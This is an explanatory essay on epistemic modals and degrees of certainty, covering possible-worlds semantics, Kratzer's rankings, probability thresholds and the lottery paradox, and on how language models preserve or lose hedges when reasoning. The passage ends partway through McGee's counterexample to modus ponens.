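# Degrees of certainty in machine reasoning: modal operators, hedged words and what language models do with them

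## What a degree of certainty is and where it appears in machine reasoning

A degree of certainty indicates how firmly the available information supports a statement. "The tenant left in May" expresses a high degree, "the tenant probably left in May" a lower one, and "the tenant might have left in May" a lower one still. Linguists call "might", "must", "probably" and similar words epistemic modals, because they relate a statement to what someone knows. A hedge is any word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim. Anyone who reasons from uncertain premises has to mark how certain each premise is and then pass the right amount of certainty on to the conclusion, which is called propagation. Logic and probability theory have long dealt with this problem. It now also concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people use them to summarize documents full of hedges and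 to draw conclusions from those documents.

A radiology report illustrates the difficulty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a chest X-ray with an enlarged empty space behind the breastbone. The radiologist wrote that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, possibly explained the space, and listed other candidates as well. Qwen3, a small language model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD outright. A chain of reasoning that passes through the paraphrase could run as follows:

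1. The enlarged space is possibly due to COPD.
2. The enlarged space is due to COPD.
3. The patient has COPD.
4. Patients with COPD need treatment for it, so this patient needs treatment for COPD.

Lines 3 and 4 follow from line 2, but line 2 does not follow from line 1, so everything after it is stated with a certainty nobody had grounds for. A clinician who saw only the end of the chain could start treating a disease that the radiologist had listed only as a possibility. The correct chain keeps the hedge to the end: the patient possibly has COPD, and so possibly needs the treatment.

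Sometimes people make the same replacement by rule. American hospitals translate diagnoses into standard codes under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If a doctor discharges an inpatient with a diagnosis of "probable", "suspected" or "possible" disease, coders must record the disease as if it existed. The CDC's stated reason is that the tests and first treatment correspond most closely to those for the established disease. For outpatients, the CDC forbids this, and coders record the symptom or abnormal test result instead. The inpatient rule may suit a record of the care a patient received. But a program that later treats the codes as facts about patients will count suspected cases as confirmed ones, because it can't tell them apart from the code alone.

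### Possible worlds, necessity and possibility

Logicians analyze "possibly" and "necessarily" by means of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, so that every statement is either true or false in it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, □A stands for "necessarily A" and ◇A for "possibly A". On the simplest account:

- □A is true exactly when A is true in every possible world.
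- ◇A is true exactly when A is true in at least one possible world.

The operators therefore behave much like "all" and "some". The analysis needs worlds because the truth of A does not determine whether A is necessary. "Dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first has to be true.

Which worlds count depends on the kind of possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates this with the possibility that Aristotle was not a philosopher. This can mean that history could have gone differently, which even someone who knows all about Aristotle's career can accept. It can also mean that the available information leaves open whether he was a philosopher. Degrees of certainty concern this second, epistemic kind of possibility, for which the relevant worlds are those the information leaves open. An epistemic necessity is then something that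 must be true given the information, even if it could have been otherwise.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply this account to everyday English. "It must be raining" means that it is raining in all the epistemically possible worlds, and "it might be raining" means that it is raining in at least one of them. Many linguists have thought that "it must be raining" is weaker than "it's raining", but Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies reject that view in "Must . . . stay . . . strong!" (2010). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they argue that "must" signals an indirect inference made without direct observation, and that this has nothing to do with how strong the claim is. If they are right, □ is still a fair translation of "must" as far as strength goes.

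Necessity and possibility are duals, meaning that negation turns one into the other. ◇A is the same as ¬□¬A, where ¬ stands for "not", so something is possible if its opposite is not necessary. In the example of Holliday and colleagues, "Mary might not have been at the wedding" is equivalent to "It's not the case that Mary must have been at the wedding". If Mary is absent in at least one open world, it is false that she is present in all of them, and vice versa. The position of the negation matters because "might not" (◇¬A) is compatible with A, whereas "cannot" (¬◇A) rules A out.

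We can use these operators to locate the error in the medical chain. Let A be "the patient has COPD" and B be "the patient needs treatment for COPD". ◇B follows from ◇A and □(A → B), which means "in every open world, if A then B", because A is true in at least one open world and B must be true there too. The chain failed because the paraphrase in effect replaced ◇A with A, which does not follow from ◇A alone.

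### Why two operators are not enough

For any given statement, the two operators and negation yield only three situations that exclude one another. The statement is true in all the open worlds, in none of them, or in some but not all. Nearly everything that people are unsure about falls into the last group. Suppose that the evidence on a patient leaves ten possibilities open, all on an equal footing:

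| Open possibilities in which the patient has COPD | "Must have COPD" | "Might have COPD" | "Probably has COPD" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | true | true | true |
| 9 of 10 | false | true | true |
| 1 of 10 | false | true | false |
| 0 of 10 | false | false | false |

If one patient has a nine in ten chance of having a disease and another has a one in ten chance, "might" applies to both and "must" to neither, although a doctor would treat them very differently. "Probably" applies only to the first patient, and no combination of □ ("must") and ◇ ("might") can express it.

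Stacking the operators does not express degrees of certainty either. In S5, the modal system that matches the simple all-worlds account, any string of boxes and diamonds is equivalent to its last operator, so "possibly possibly A" is equivalent to "possibly A", and "possibly necessarily A" to "necessarily A". Weaker systems among the modal logics presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do distinguish some of these strings, but they do so by varying which worlds are relevant to which others, and that still gives no world more weight than another. To distinguish "probably" from "possibly", an account has to add either a ranking of the worlds or a number.

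### Probability, language models and chains of thought

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a statement is, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, distinguish the frequentist view, in which the number is how often an event happens when an experiment is repeated many times, from the Bayesian view, in which it is a degree of belief. A probability of 0.3 for COPD can thus mean that three in ten patients with such an X-ray have the disease, or that a doctor's degree of belief that this patient has it is 0.3.

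Calibration connects degrees of belief to frequencies by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 45 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.45 should be right. Because calibration is a property of many answers taken together, a single wrong answer at 0.9 doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. About one in ten such answers should be wrong.

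A language model also computes probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. In their example, after the text "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its token probabilities, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34.

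A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that each prediction depends on the model's own earlier output as well as on the user's text. Earlier sentences in a chain of thought therefore serve as premises for later ones. If "possibly due to COPD" becomes "due to COPD" in the second sentence, later sentences build on the stronger claim, even though the original report is still in the input.

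### Stated certainty and the model's own confidence

Two kinds of certainty are easy to confuse when a language model reasons about an uncertain matter. Stated certainty is the certainty that a text expresses about a claim, whoever holds it. The model's own confidence is how sure the model is of its answer. Suppose someone gives a model the radiologist's sentence and asks whether it follows that the patient has COPD. The correct answer is no, and a good model should be almost sure of it. The stated certainty of the diagnosis is low and the model's confidence in its answer is high, and these do not conflict. Belem and colleagues similarly separate the certainty that a text expresses from whether the claim is true and from whether the model is calibrated.

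The probability a model gives a token can differ widely from the probability of the event the token describes. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance events. Each prompt had a plain version ("flip a coin") and an explicit one ("flip a fair coin"), and each version was run five times. A fair coin lands heads with a probability of 0.5, but both models answered "heads" all ten times, and GPT-4.1 gave that token a probability of 0.999 even when the prompt included the word "fair". Entropy, defined as −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It was about 0.008 bits for GPT-4.1, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. When asked to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 answered 4 every time, with a token probability of 0.92, whereas the probability of rolling a 4 is 0.167.

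All of these answers were permissible, since heads is a possible result of a flip. The token probability measured how settled the model's output was, and a user who took 0.999 for the chance of heads would be badly wrong. A coin flip is a peculiar test, because no single answer is correct, and a model that always writes "heads" might still give the right chance of heads if asked for it. An earlier experiment by Lovering and colleagues, which Toney-Wails and Wails discuss, comes closer to ordinary reasoning from premises. In that experiment, the text fixed the probabilities by saying that a bag holds 17 red and 99 blue marbles and that someone draws one without looking. The stated certainty of "blue" is 99/116, or about 0.85, but the models' token probabilities did not follow the numbers in the text.

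The model's own confidence is also hard to measure, and researchers estimate it in several ways. They can read off token probabilities, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or examine the activations inside the network. Sometimes the methods agree. When Holliday and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to OpenAI's models repeatedly, the frequencies of the answers closely matched the token probabilities. For longer answers the token probabilities are harder to interpret. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a 2026 paper on mathematical and other reasoning text, would be

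 reason enough for caution. The comparison in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* covers word-like tokens, punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits. A token's certainty varies with its category and with its position inside a word, so an average over a whole response partly reflects what kinds of token the response contains.

If a model outputs "I am 90% sure", the 90 is generated text like any other. The glossary in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists a printed probability as a separate channel from the probability of the next token and that of a complete phrase. The printed figure is not guaranteed to match either of them.

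There is some evidence that the certainty a model expresses when rewriting a claim also doesn't closely track its own view of that claim. Belem and colleagues suspected that models might strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they oppose. They elicited each model's stance on a set of scientific findings and compared it with how the model changed the certainty of those findings when rewriting them. The correlation was about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, too small to explain the changes.

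There are three main approaches to marking degrees of certainty. The first keeps the modal operators and ranks possible worlds, which gives "probably" its own meaning without numbers. The second treats every grade as a probability and counts "probably" as true above some threshold. The third uses ordinary hedged words and accepts their vagueness. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. The approaches differ on how much certainty a conclusion keeps after several uncertain steps, and therefore on what a language model should do with a hedged premise. Researchers have run experiments on whether models read hedged words as distinct grades, infer correctly from them, carry them through several steps and preserve them in rewriting. They have also studied whether a model's hedges match its own confidence, and whether the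 network encodes degrees of certainty internally.

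## Certainty as an ordering of possibilities

People easily compare likelihoods without numbers. Someone waiting for a letter can judge that it is more likely late than lost without knowing the chance of either. In 1959, C. L. Hamblin doubted that a person who says "I shall probably be in the library this afternoon" is using the mathematical concept of probability, even vaguely. The probability theorist B. O. Koopman had gone further in 1940, describing numerical probability as a mathematical construct that people can derive from the basic intuition only under very special conditions, and not as part of the intuition itself. *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals* (Holliday and Icard, 2013) cites both and compares likelihood with height. People can tell who is taller without measuring anyone, and linguists who study "taller than" typically assume as little as possible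 about the underlying scale.

Numerical probabilities can also include information that nobody has. If a doctor knows only that one diagnosis is more plausible than another, assigning them 0.6 and 0.4 bases every later step of the reasoning on an invented ratio. An ordering records only which diagnosis is more plausible.

### From a ranking of worlds to "probably"

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the best-known account of this kind in papers from 1981 and 1991 and expanded it in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012), the version she asks readers to rely on. Kratzer starts from a body of information, which determines the open worlds. She then adds a set of propositions called an ordering source. For degrees of certainty, these propositions describe what is plausible or typical in the normal course of events. One world ranks at least as high as another if every proposition in the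 ordering source that is true in the second is also true in the first. As the encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* explains, the same apparatus covers obligations, where the ordering source might be the traffic bylaws.

Suppose that someone posted a letter on Monday and wonders on Thursday what became of it. Letters normally arrive within two days, and they normally go to the right address. The available information leaves four worlds open:

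| World | Letter arrived on time | Letter went to the right address |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes |
| w₂ | no | yes |
| w₃ | yes | no |
| w₄ | no | no |

World w₁ ranks highest and w₄ lowest. Neither w₂ nor w₃ ranks at least as high as the other, because each is normal in a way the other is not. Kratzer's rankings can therefore leave pairs of worlds incomparable.

It remains to get from a ranking of worlds to a ranking of propositions. A proposition corresponds to the set of open worlds in which it is true, so "the letter arrived on time" is {w₁, w₃}. In the 1991 version, Kratzer compares such sets by a method that David Lewis had introduced in 1973:

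- A is at least as likely as B if, for every B-world, some A-world ranks at least as high.
- A is more likely than B if A is at least as likely as B, but B is not at least as likely as A.
- "Probably A" is true if A is more likely than its negation.

In the example, w₁ ranks strictly above both worlds in which the letter was late, so "The letter probably arrived on time" is true. The method also orders the familiar grades correctly, since □A implies "probably A" and "probably A" implies ◇A.

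### The disjunction problem

Lewis's method can give wrong results when several possibilities rank equally. A roll of a fair die has six possible worlds, one for each face, and all have the same rank. Under Lewis's method, "it lands on 1" is at least as likely as "it lands on 2 to 6" if, for each of the five worlds in the second proposition, some world in the first ranks at least as high. The first proposition contains only one world, but that world ties with all five, and the definition allows it to be matched with each of them. Rolling a 1 therefore comes out at least as likely as rolling 2 to 6, although the chances are 1/6 and 5/6.

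The philosopher Seth Yalcin and the linguist Daniel Lassiter pressed this objection, now known as the disjunction problem. If A is at least as likely as B and at least as likely as C, the definition makes A at least as likely as "B or C", because every world in "B or C" is in B or C and so is already matched by an A-world. Marushak's *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* illustrates the problem with a coin. If heads is as likely as tails, the definition makes heads as likely as any proposition.

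The account gives other wrong verdicts on the die for the same reason. It makes "It will probably land on 2 to 6" false, since that proposition only ties with its negation. It also ranks rolling a 1 as at least as likely as rolling 1 to 6. Rolling 1 to 6 is certain and therefore probable, yet the account makes "it will probably land on 1" false. Kratzer could not remove the faulty inference and keep the rest, because it is a key axiom of the complete logic for Lewis's method. Holliday and Icard cite a proof of this by Joseph Halpern.

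A related fault concerns "and", and matters more for chains of reasoning. Take a total ranking, one in which any two worlds are comparable, with finitely many worlds. On such a ranking "probably A" is true exactly when A holds in all the top-ranked worlds:

1. If A holds in all of them, the best A-worlds outrank every world in which A is false, so A is more likely than its negation.
2. If A fails in even one of them, that world ranks at least as high as every A-world, so the negation of A is at least as likely as A.

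Suppose that "probably A" and "probably B" are both true. Then A and B both hold in all the top-ranked worlds, so "probably both A and B" is also true. The same reasoning works for a hundred claims. The result resembles the rule that a conclusion is as certain as its weakest premise. Accounts that define "probably" by a probability threshold can't allow this inference in general without running into the lottery paradox.

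The letter example shows why the inference is wrong. Its ranking is not total, but w₁ is alone at the top, which has the same effect. The letter probably arrived on time and probably went to the right address, so by Lewis's method it probably did both. But suppose the chances of w₁ to w₄ are 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, which fits the ranking. The letter then had a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 65% chance of going to the right address, but only a 40% chance of doing both.

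### Matching worlds one to one

In 2012 Kratzer proposed another way to compare propositions, on which A is at least as likely as B unless some world only in B ranks above every world only in A. Lassiter pointed out that the same problem arises whenever the propositions have no worlds in common. In the die example, no world in "2 to 6" ranks above the 1-world, so rolling a 1 still counts as at least as likely as rolling 2 to 6.

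Holliday and Icard instead made a small change to Lewis's definition. Each B-world must be paired with a different A-world that ranks at least as high, so the pairing is an injection from the B-worlds to the A-worlds. Rolling a 1 is still at least as likely as rolling a 2, because the 2-world can be paired with the 1-world. But rolling a 1 is no longer at least as likely as rolling 2 to 6, because the five worlds in "2 to 6" need five different partners and "1" contains only one world. Since the 1-world can be paired with the 2-world, rolling 2 to 6 is strictly more likely than rolling a 1, and "it will probably land on 2 to 6" is true. When finitely many worlds all have the same rank, the method amounts to counting them.

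| Claim | Lewis's matching | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 is at least as likely as a 2 | true | true |
| A 1 is at least as likely as 2 to 6 | true | false |
| The die will probably land on 2 to 6 | false | true |
| The letter probably arrived on time | true | true |
| The letter probably went to the right address | true | true |
| The letter probably arrived on time at the right address | true | false |

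For the claim that the letter arrived on time, w₂ pairs with w₁ and w₄ with w₃. For the claim about the right address, w₃ pairs with w₁ and w₄ with w₂. The combined claim holds only in w₁, which cannot be paired with all three other worlds at once, so "probably both" no longer follows.

Its negation isn't probable either, because none of the other three worlds ranks as high as w₁. The ranking does not determine whether the proposition or its negation is more likely. If the four chances were 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the order of the worlds would be the same, but there would be a 70% chance that the letter had done both. Lewis's method draws a conclusion here that the ranking doesn't support. Holliday and Icard argue that a ranking of worlds often contains too little information to rank all propositions, and that a good method should leave such cases undecided.

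Their method also passes the tests that linguists had used against Kratzer. It validates all thirteen intuitively valid inference patterns on a list drawn mostly from Yalcin, and none of the three invalid ones. Marushak reports that Harrison-Trainor and colleagues later made the relation to probability precise. If the rankings meet a condition on infinite sequences of worlds, the logic is exactly that of a set of probability assignments, where A is at least as likely as B only if every assignment in the set agrees. The logic of a single probability assignment differs only slightly, in that it makes any two propositions comparable.

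### What remains in dispute

The repair leaves open how much of probability theory belongs to the meaning of "likely". One plausible rule is that shared possibilities cancel. "Brazil or Qatar is at least as likely to win the World Cup as the U.S. or Qatar" then amounts to "Brazil is at least as likely to win as the U.S." In a preliminary online study by Holliday and Icard, participants unanimously accepted equivalences of this sort. But probability theory requires more than cancellation, as these four claims show:

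- Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

No assignment of probabilities makes all four claims true. If we add up the probabilities of the favored teams in each claim, Argentina, China and Denmark each count twice, and Brazil and England once. The teams on the other side give the same total, but the favored total would have to be larger because each favored group is supposed to be more probable. Yet cancellation and the other basic rules for comparing likelihoods allow all four claims together. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered an ordering of this kind in 1959 and showed that any such example needs at least five possibilities.

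Holliday and Icard doubt that ordinary speakers have clear intuitions about anything so complicated, and tentatively conclude that intuitions about what follows from what can't justify building full probability into "at least as likely as". This counts against probability as a theory of meaning, but also against their own repair, since one-to-one matching rules out the four claims too. Intuitions are unreliable in any case. Tversky and Kahneman found that people sometimes judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, which no serious account of likelihood permits.

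A different objection is that, with infinitely many possibilities, a proposition can be at least as likely as a certainty without being probable. Marushak imagines someone who knows that the number of stars is finite and considers every number equally likely. Each number can be paired with its double, which is even, so "the number of stars is even" comes out at least as likely as "there is some number of stars", which is certain. But the even and odd numbers can also be paired with each other, so "the number is probably even" is false.

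Holliday and Icard avoid this result by excluding rankings that contain an infinite sequence of different worlds, each ranking at least as high as the one before. Marushak replies that this restriction rules out the stargazer's state of mind, which seems coherent. It also rules out an empty ordering source whenever infinitely many worlds are open, because an empty source ranks them all equally. Probability theory can represent the stargazer's case, but only by giving every particular number of stars a probability of zero. The claim that there are exactly a googol stars would then be no more likely than a contradiction. Marushak therefore adds a rule that anything possible ranks above the impossible, whatever its probability.

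Both approaches therefore need a fix, and Marushak judges that the one for probability has fewer drawbacks. The objection can matter in practice even when a doctor's list of diagnoses is finite, because a complete possible world also fixes the exact temperature of the room and countless other irrelevant details. One-to-one matching works for a die or a list of diagnoses only because we have already grouped those worlds into a few cases.

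A bare ranking of possibilities also has no natural way to represent the figure in "There is a 70% chance of rain", which is ordinary English. The repair makes Kratzer's theory less unified, because the original used a single method of comparison for likelihood and obligation. Marushak notes that the inference that fails for likelihood is arguably valid for comparisons of what ought to happen, so each kind of modal would need its own method.

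### How strong is "must"?

"Must" ranks near the top of any scale of certainty, but linguists disagree about whether it ranks above or below a plain assertion. On the all-worlds account, "must A" entails A, because whatever people know is true, so the actual world is always among those their knowledge leaves open. Yet "the keys must be in the kitchen drawer" sounds less confident than "the keys are in the kitchen drawer". Lauri Karttunen pointed out this puzzle in 1972.

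Kratzer's solution uses the ordering so that "must A" requires A to be true only in the most normal open worlds. The actual world may be abnormal, so A can turn out false. This weaker "must" is hard to keep above "probably" on the scale. If the two words use the same finite, total ranking, Lewis's method gives them the same meaning, because both require A to hold in all the top-ranked worlds. With one-to-one matching, the letter "must" have arrived on time at the right address, since it did so in w₁, but the ranking doesn't make that probable. A defender of weak "must" could reply that the two words use different standards of normality, but would then have to explain why.

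Von Fintel and Gillies (2010) argue that "must" is never weak and that linguists have mistaken indirectness for weakness. A woman who looks out at pouring rain would not say "it must be raining". If she sees people come in with wet umbrellas, and knows that only rain could explain them, she can say it without any doubt. Someone who knows that a ball is in box A, B or C, and has ruled out A and B, can say "it must be in C" with complete certainty. In *Still going strong* (2021), they build this into the definition. "Must A" presupposes that no single piece of the speaker's direct information settles A, and it is true if A follows from all of that information combined.

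Their main evidence is that "must" does not combine with expressions of doubt. "It must be raining but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory. A speaker whose forecast fails can say "I only said it might be raining", but can hardly say "I only said it must be raining". When people see wet umbrellas but have slight doubt because a film crew with rain machines is nearby, they prefer "it's probably raining" to "it must be raining".

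Lassiter found counterexamples in real texts. In one, the seller of an old Mustang whose speedometer showed 38,000 miles wrote that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Like his opponents, Lassiter thinks "must" indicates inference, but he argues that it does not require the top of the scale. In a probabilistic version of this view, a high enough probability suffices. Von Fintel and Gillies respond that such speakers change which possibilities they are considering halfway through. They argue that if the speakers were asked whether they still think it must be so, given their doubt, they would have to drop either the "must" or the doubt.

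Experiments by Del Pinal and Waldon in 2019 partly supported each side. Participants accepted sentences like the seller's to a significant degree, but also distinguished "I only said it must be raining" from the same excuse with "99.9% certain". Chung and Mascarenhas, in *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, instead tie epistemic modals to how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, while keeping a common core of meaning for the uses of modals that express knowledge and obligation.

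The disagreement affects even short arguments. In an example from von Fintel and Gillies, if Carl is at the party then Lenny must be, and Carl is there, so Lenny is there too. The conclusion follows if "must" is strong, as in the all-worlds account that Holliday and colleagues adopt for their tests of language models. If, as Lassiter holds, the premises only nearly entail the conclusion, each such step in a longer chain can lose a little certainty. The disagreement also matters when rewriting "the patient must have COPD" as "the patient has COPD". On the strong reading, the rewrite loses only the signal that somebody inferred the diagnosis. On the weak reading, it overstates how certain the diagnosis is, and the seller's sentence suggests that some writers do use "must" in the weak sense.

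## Certainty as probability

If degrees of certainty are probabilities, each hedged word covers a range of numbers between 0 and 1, and "The tenant probably left in May" is true when the probability that the tenant left in May is high enough. Linguists long shared Hamblin's doubt that ordinary speakers mean numerical probabilities by such words. According to Marushak, opinion has since shifted strikingly. Two of the main works behind the shift are Yalcin's "Probability Operators" (2010), which listed the inferences a theory of "probably" should get right, and Lassiter's book *Graded Modality* (2017).

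The case for treating certainty as probability is partly grammatical. "Likely" and "certain" come in degrees, as "tall" and "full" do. Something can be very likely, more likely than something else, or completely certain. Lassiter argues in *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* that "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" share a single scale with a bottom and a top, and that this scale is numerical probability. Holliday and Icard explain that linguists test whether a scale has a top by putting "completely" before the adjective. "Completely flat" makes sense but "completely tall" does not, so flatness has a maximum and height has none. They also note that linguists still disagree about whether "likely" belongs on a scale of this kind.

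"Might" and "must" offer no such clues, because nobody says "very must". In a passage that Corfield quotes in *Lassiter, Graded Modality*, Lassiter plans to start with words that clearly come in degrees, then use their logical relations to "might" and "must" to uncover the hidden structure of those two words.

The other argument for probability is logical. The probabilities of incompatible statements add up, so the disjunction problem never arises, and probability passes every test on the list that Holliday and Icard use. But their own one-to-one matching passes them all too, so the tests are evidence against Kratzer's original ranking, not against rankings in general.

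### Three words on one scale

Write Pr(A) for the probability of A. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, counts "probably A" as true when Pr(A) is above 0.5. Lassiter, following the philosopher Eric Swanson, gives "might" a threshold too, a small number θ. By duality, "must A" then requires the probability of not-A to be at most θ, and so the probability of A to be at least 1 − θ. If θ is 0.05, the scale looks like this:

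| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| "Might A" | Pr(A) > 0.05 |
| "Probably A" | Pr(A) > 0.5 |
| "Must A" | Pr(A) ≥ 0.95 |

A positive θ has odd results. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a 0.001 chance of winning. If θ is higher than that, "ticket 1 might win" is false and "ticket 1 must lose" is true, although most ticket holders would say the opposite. Holliday and Icard point out that A can also be more likely than B even though "might A" is false. Yalcin avoids both results by keeping the possible-worlds account for "might", on which one open world is enough, and using a threshold only for "probably".

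### What follows from "probably"

These verdicts hold on the scale above. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests language models on most of these patterns.

| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Must A", so "probably A" | yes | 0.95 is above 0.5 |
| "Probably A", so "might A" | yes | 0.5 is above 0.05 |
| "Probably A", so "not probably not-A" | yes | A and not-A cannot both exceed 0.5 |
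| "Probably both A and B", so "probably A" | yes | A is true whenever both are |
| "Probably A", so "probably A or B" | yes | "A or B" is true whenever A is |
| "B is at least as likely as A" and "probably A", so "probably B" | yes | Pr(B) ≥ Pr(A) > 0.5 |
| "Might A", so "probably A" | no | Pr(A) could be 0.1 |
| "Probably A", so "A" | no | Pr(A) could be 0.6, and A false |
| "Probably A" and "probably B", so "probably both" | no | three lottery tickets |

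The last inference is the one that Lewis's method wrongly allowed. To see why it fails, take a lottery with three tickets, exactly one of which wins, and give each ticket the same chance:

1. Ticket 1 loses with a probability of 2/3, so it probably loses.
2. Ticket 2 loses with a probability of 2/3, so it probably loses.
3. Tickets 1 and 2 both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has a probability of 1/3. So it is false that they probably both lose.

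In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket probably loses, yet the probability that all three lose is zero. Raising the threshold for "probably" doesn't help, because a lottery with more tickets produces the same result. With 101 tickets, each one loses with a probability just above 0.99, and the probability that they all lose is still zero.

### The lottery paradox

"Ticket 1 probably loses", "ticket 2 probably loses" and "ticket 3 probably loses" are all true, and one person can consistently believe all three. The paradox arises when a reasoner drops "probably" from these sentences.

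The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the resulting paradox in 1961. As Lissia, in *From McGee’s puzzle to the Lottery Paradox*, presents it, two plausible principles conflict:

- **The Lockean thesis:** It is rational to believe a statement exactly when its probability reaches some threshold below 1.
- **Belief closure:** Rational belief extends to whatever follows logically from the things one rationally believes.

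In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. By the Lockean thesis, with a threshold of 0.999 or lower, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By closure, it is then rational to believe that every ticket will lose, although one of them is certain to win. A program that deletes "probably" whenever a probability exceeds 0.99, and then reasons from the bare statements, can reach a conclusion that is certainly false even if every inference is valid.

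Lissia sees two ways to avoid the contradiction, which are to give up closure or the Lockean thesis. Hannes Leitgeb changes the thesis by requiring that the probability of a believed statement stay above 0.5 whatever compatible information the believer learns. Suppose that someone learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is compatible with ticket 1 losing, but it lowers the chance of that from 0.999 to 0.5. The belief that ticket 1 will lose therefore fails the test, at least while the believer is considering every ticket separately. Leitgeb's condition blocks the contradiction, but it also rules out a belief that is almost certainly true. Keeping the hedge or the number avoids having to choose between closure and the thesis.

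### Marbles and modus tollens

Modus tollens is the rule that "if A, then B" and "not B" together yield "not A". Yalcin argues that it fails when B contains a word like "likely". The example uses an urn with 100 marbles:

| | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Small | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 40 are big, 40 are red, and 30 are both. Someone draws one at random and hides it under a cup. "If the marble is big, then it's likely red" is acceptable because 30 of the 40 big marbles are red, and "the marble is not likely red" is acceptable because only 40 of all 100 are. Modus tollens would then yield "the marble is not big", but there is still a 40% chance that it is big. In the conditional, "likely" concerns the share of red among the big marbles, while in the second sentence it concerns the share in the whole urn.

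The premises don't even make it probable that the marble is small. In another of Yalcin's cases, there is a 40% chance that the marble is big and red, a 30% chance that it is big and not red, and a 30% chance that it is small and not red. The probability that the marble is red is 0.4, but if it is big, that probability is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Both premises are again acceptable, but the probability that the marble is big is 0.7.

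This case also shows that the position of a hedge can affect whether an argument is valid. Hasan and colleagues count a pattern they call Chancy Modus Tollens as valid. In their example, if Savir is going to the party then Ashwin is going, and Ashwin is probably not going, so Savir is probably not going. This is valid if the conditional is certain, because Savir then can't be more likely to go than Ashwin. But their formula for the pattern also puts "probably" on the conditional, and that version is invalid. In Yalcin's second case, if the marble is big, it is probably red, and it is probably not red, yet it is probably big.

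A defender of modus tollens can say that "likely" governs the whole conditional, as in "It's likely that, if the marble is big, it's red". "The marble is not likely red" would then not be the negation of the conditional's second half, and the argument would not be an instance of modus tollens. Yalcin replies with a conditional that hedges only part of its second half: if Sally is at the party, Isaac is there and Steve probably is too. Anyone who learns that Sally is there can conclude without a hedge that Isaac is there. If "probably" governed the whole conditional, they could conclude only that he is probably there.

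Others suspect that "likely" changes its meaning between the premises. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports that Una Stojnić has challenged the marble example for neglecting this kind of dependence on context. Yalcin agrees that "likely" in the conditional draws on more information, but attributes this to the "if"-clause. On his view, the word means the same thing each time, and the clause changes the information it applies to. Kratzer's theory of conditionals supports a similar diagnosis, since it treats "if the marble is big" as restricting the possibilities that "likely" ranges over. On that theory, "likely red" is not a separate part of the conditional that someone could deny, and Yalcin concludes that modus tollens would then rest on a mistake about the form of such sentences.

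These disputes are about how to describe the failure. On all of these views, a reasoner reaches the wrong conclusion about the marble if it matches "likely red" in the conditional with "not likely red" in the other premise and applies the rule mechanically. The rule is safe when the sentences contain no modal words. If every big marble is red and this marble is not red, it is not big. The rule is also safe when the hedge is part of what somebody believes. Suppose that if the marble is big, John believes it is probably red. If John does not believe it is probably red, the marble is not big.

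### Reagan, Carter and Anderson

Modus ponens, the rule that "if A, then B" and "A" yield "B", seems even harder to doubt. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, used the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. To make the example explicit, suppose that their chances were 70%, 25% and 5%:

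| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson | 1 |
| A Republican will win | 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 |
| If it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson | 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17 |

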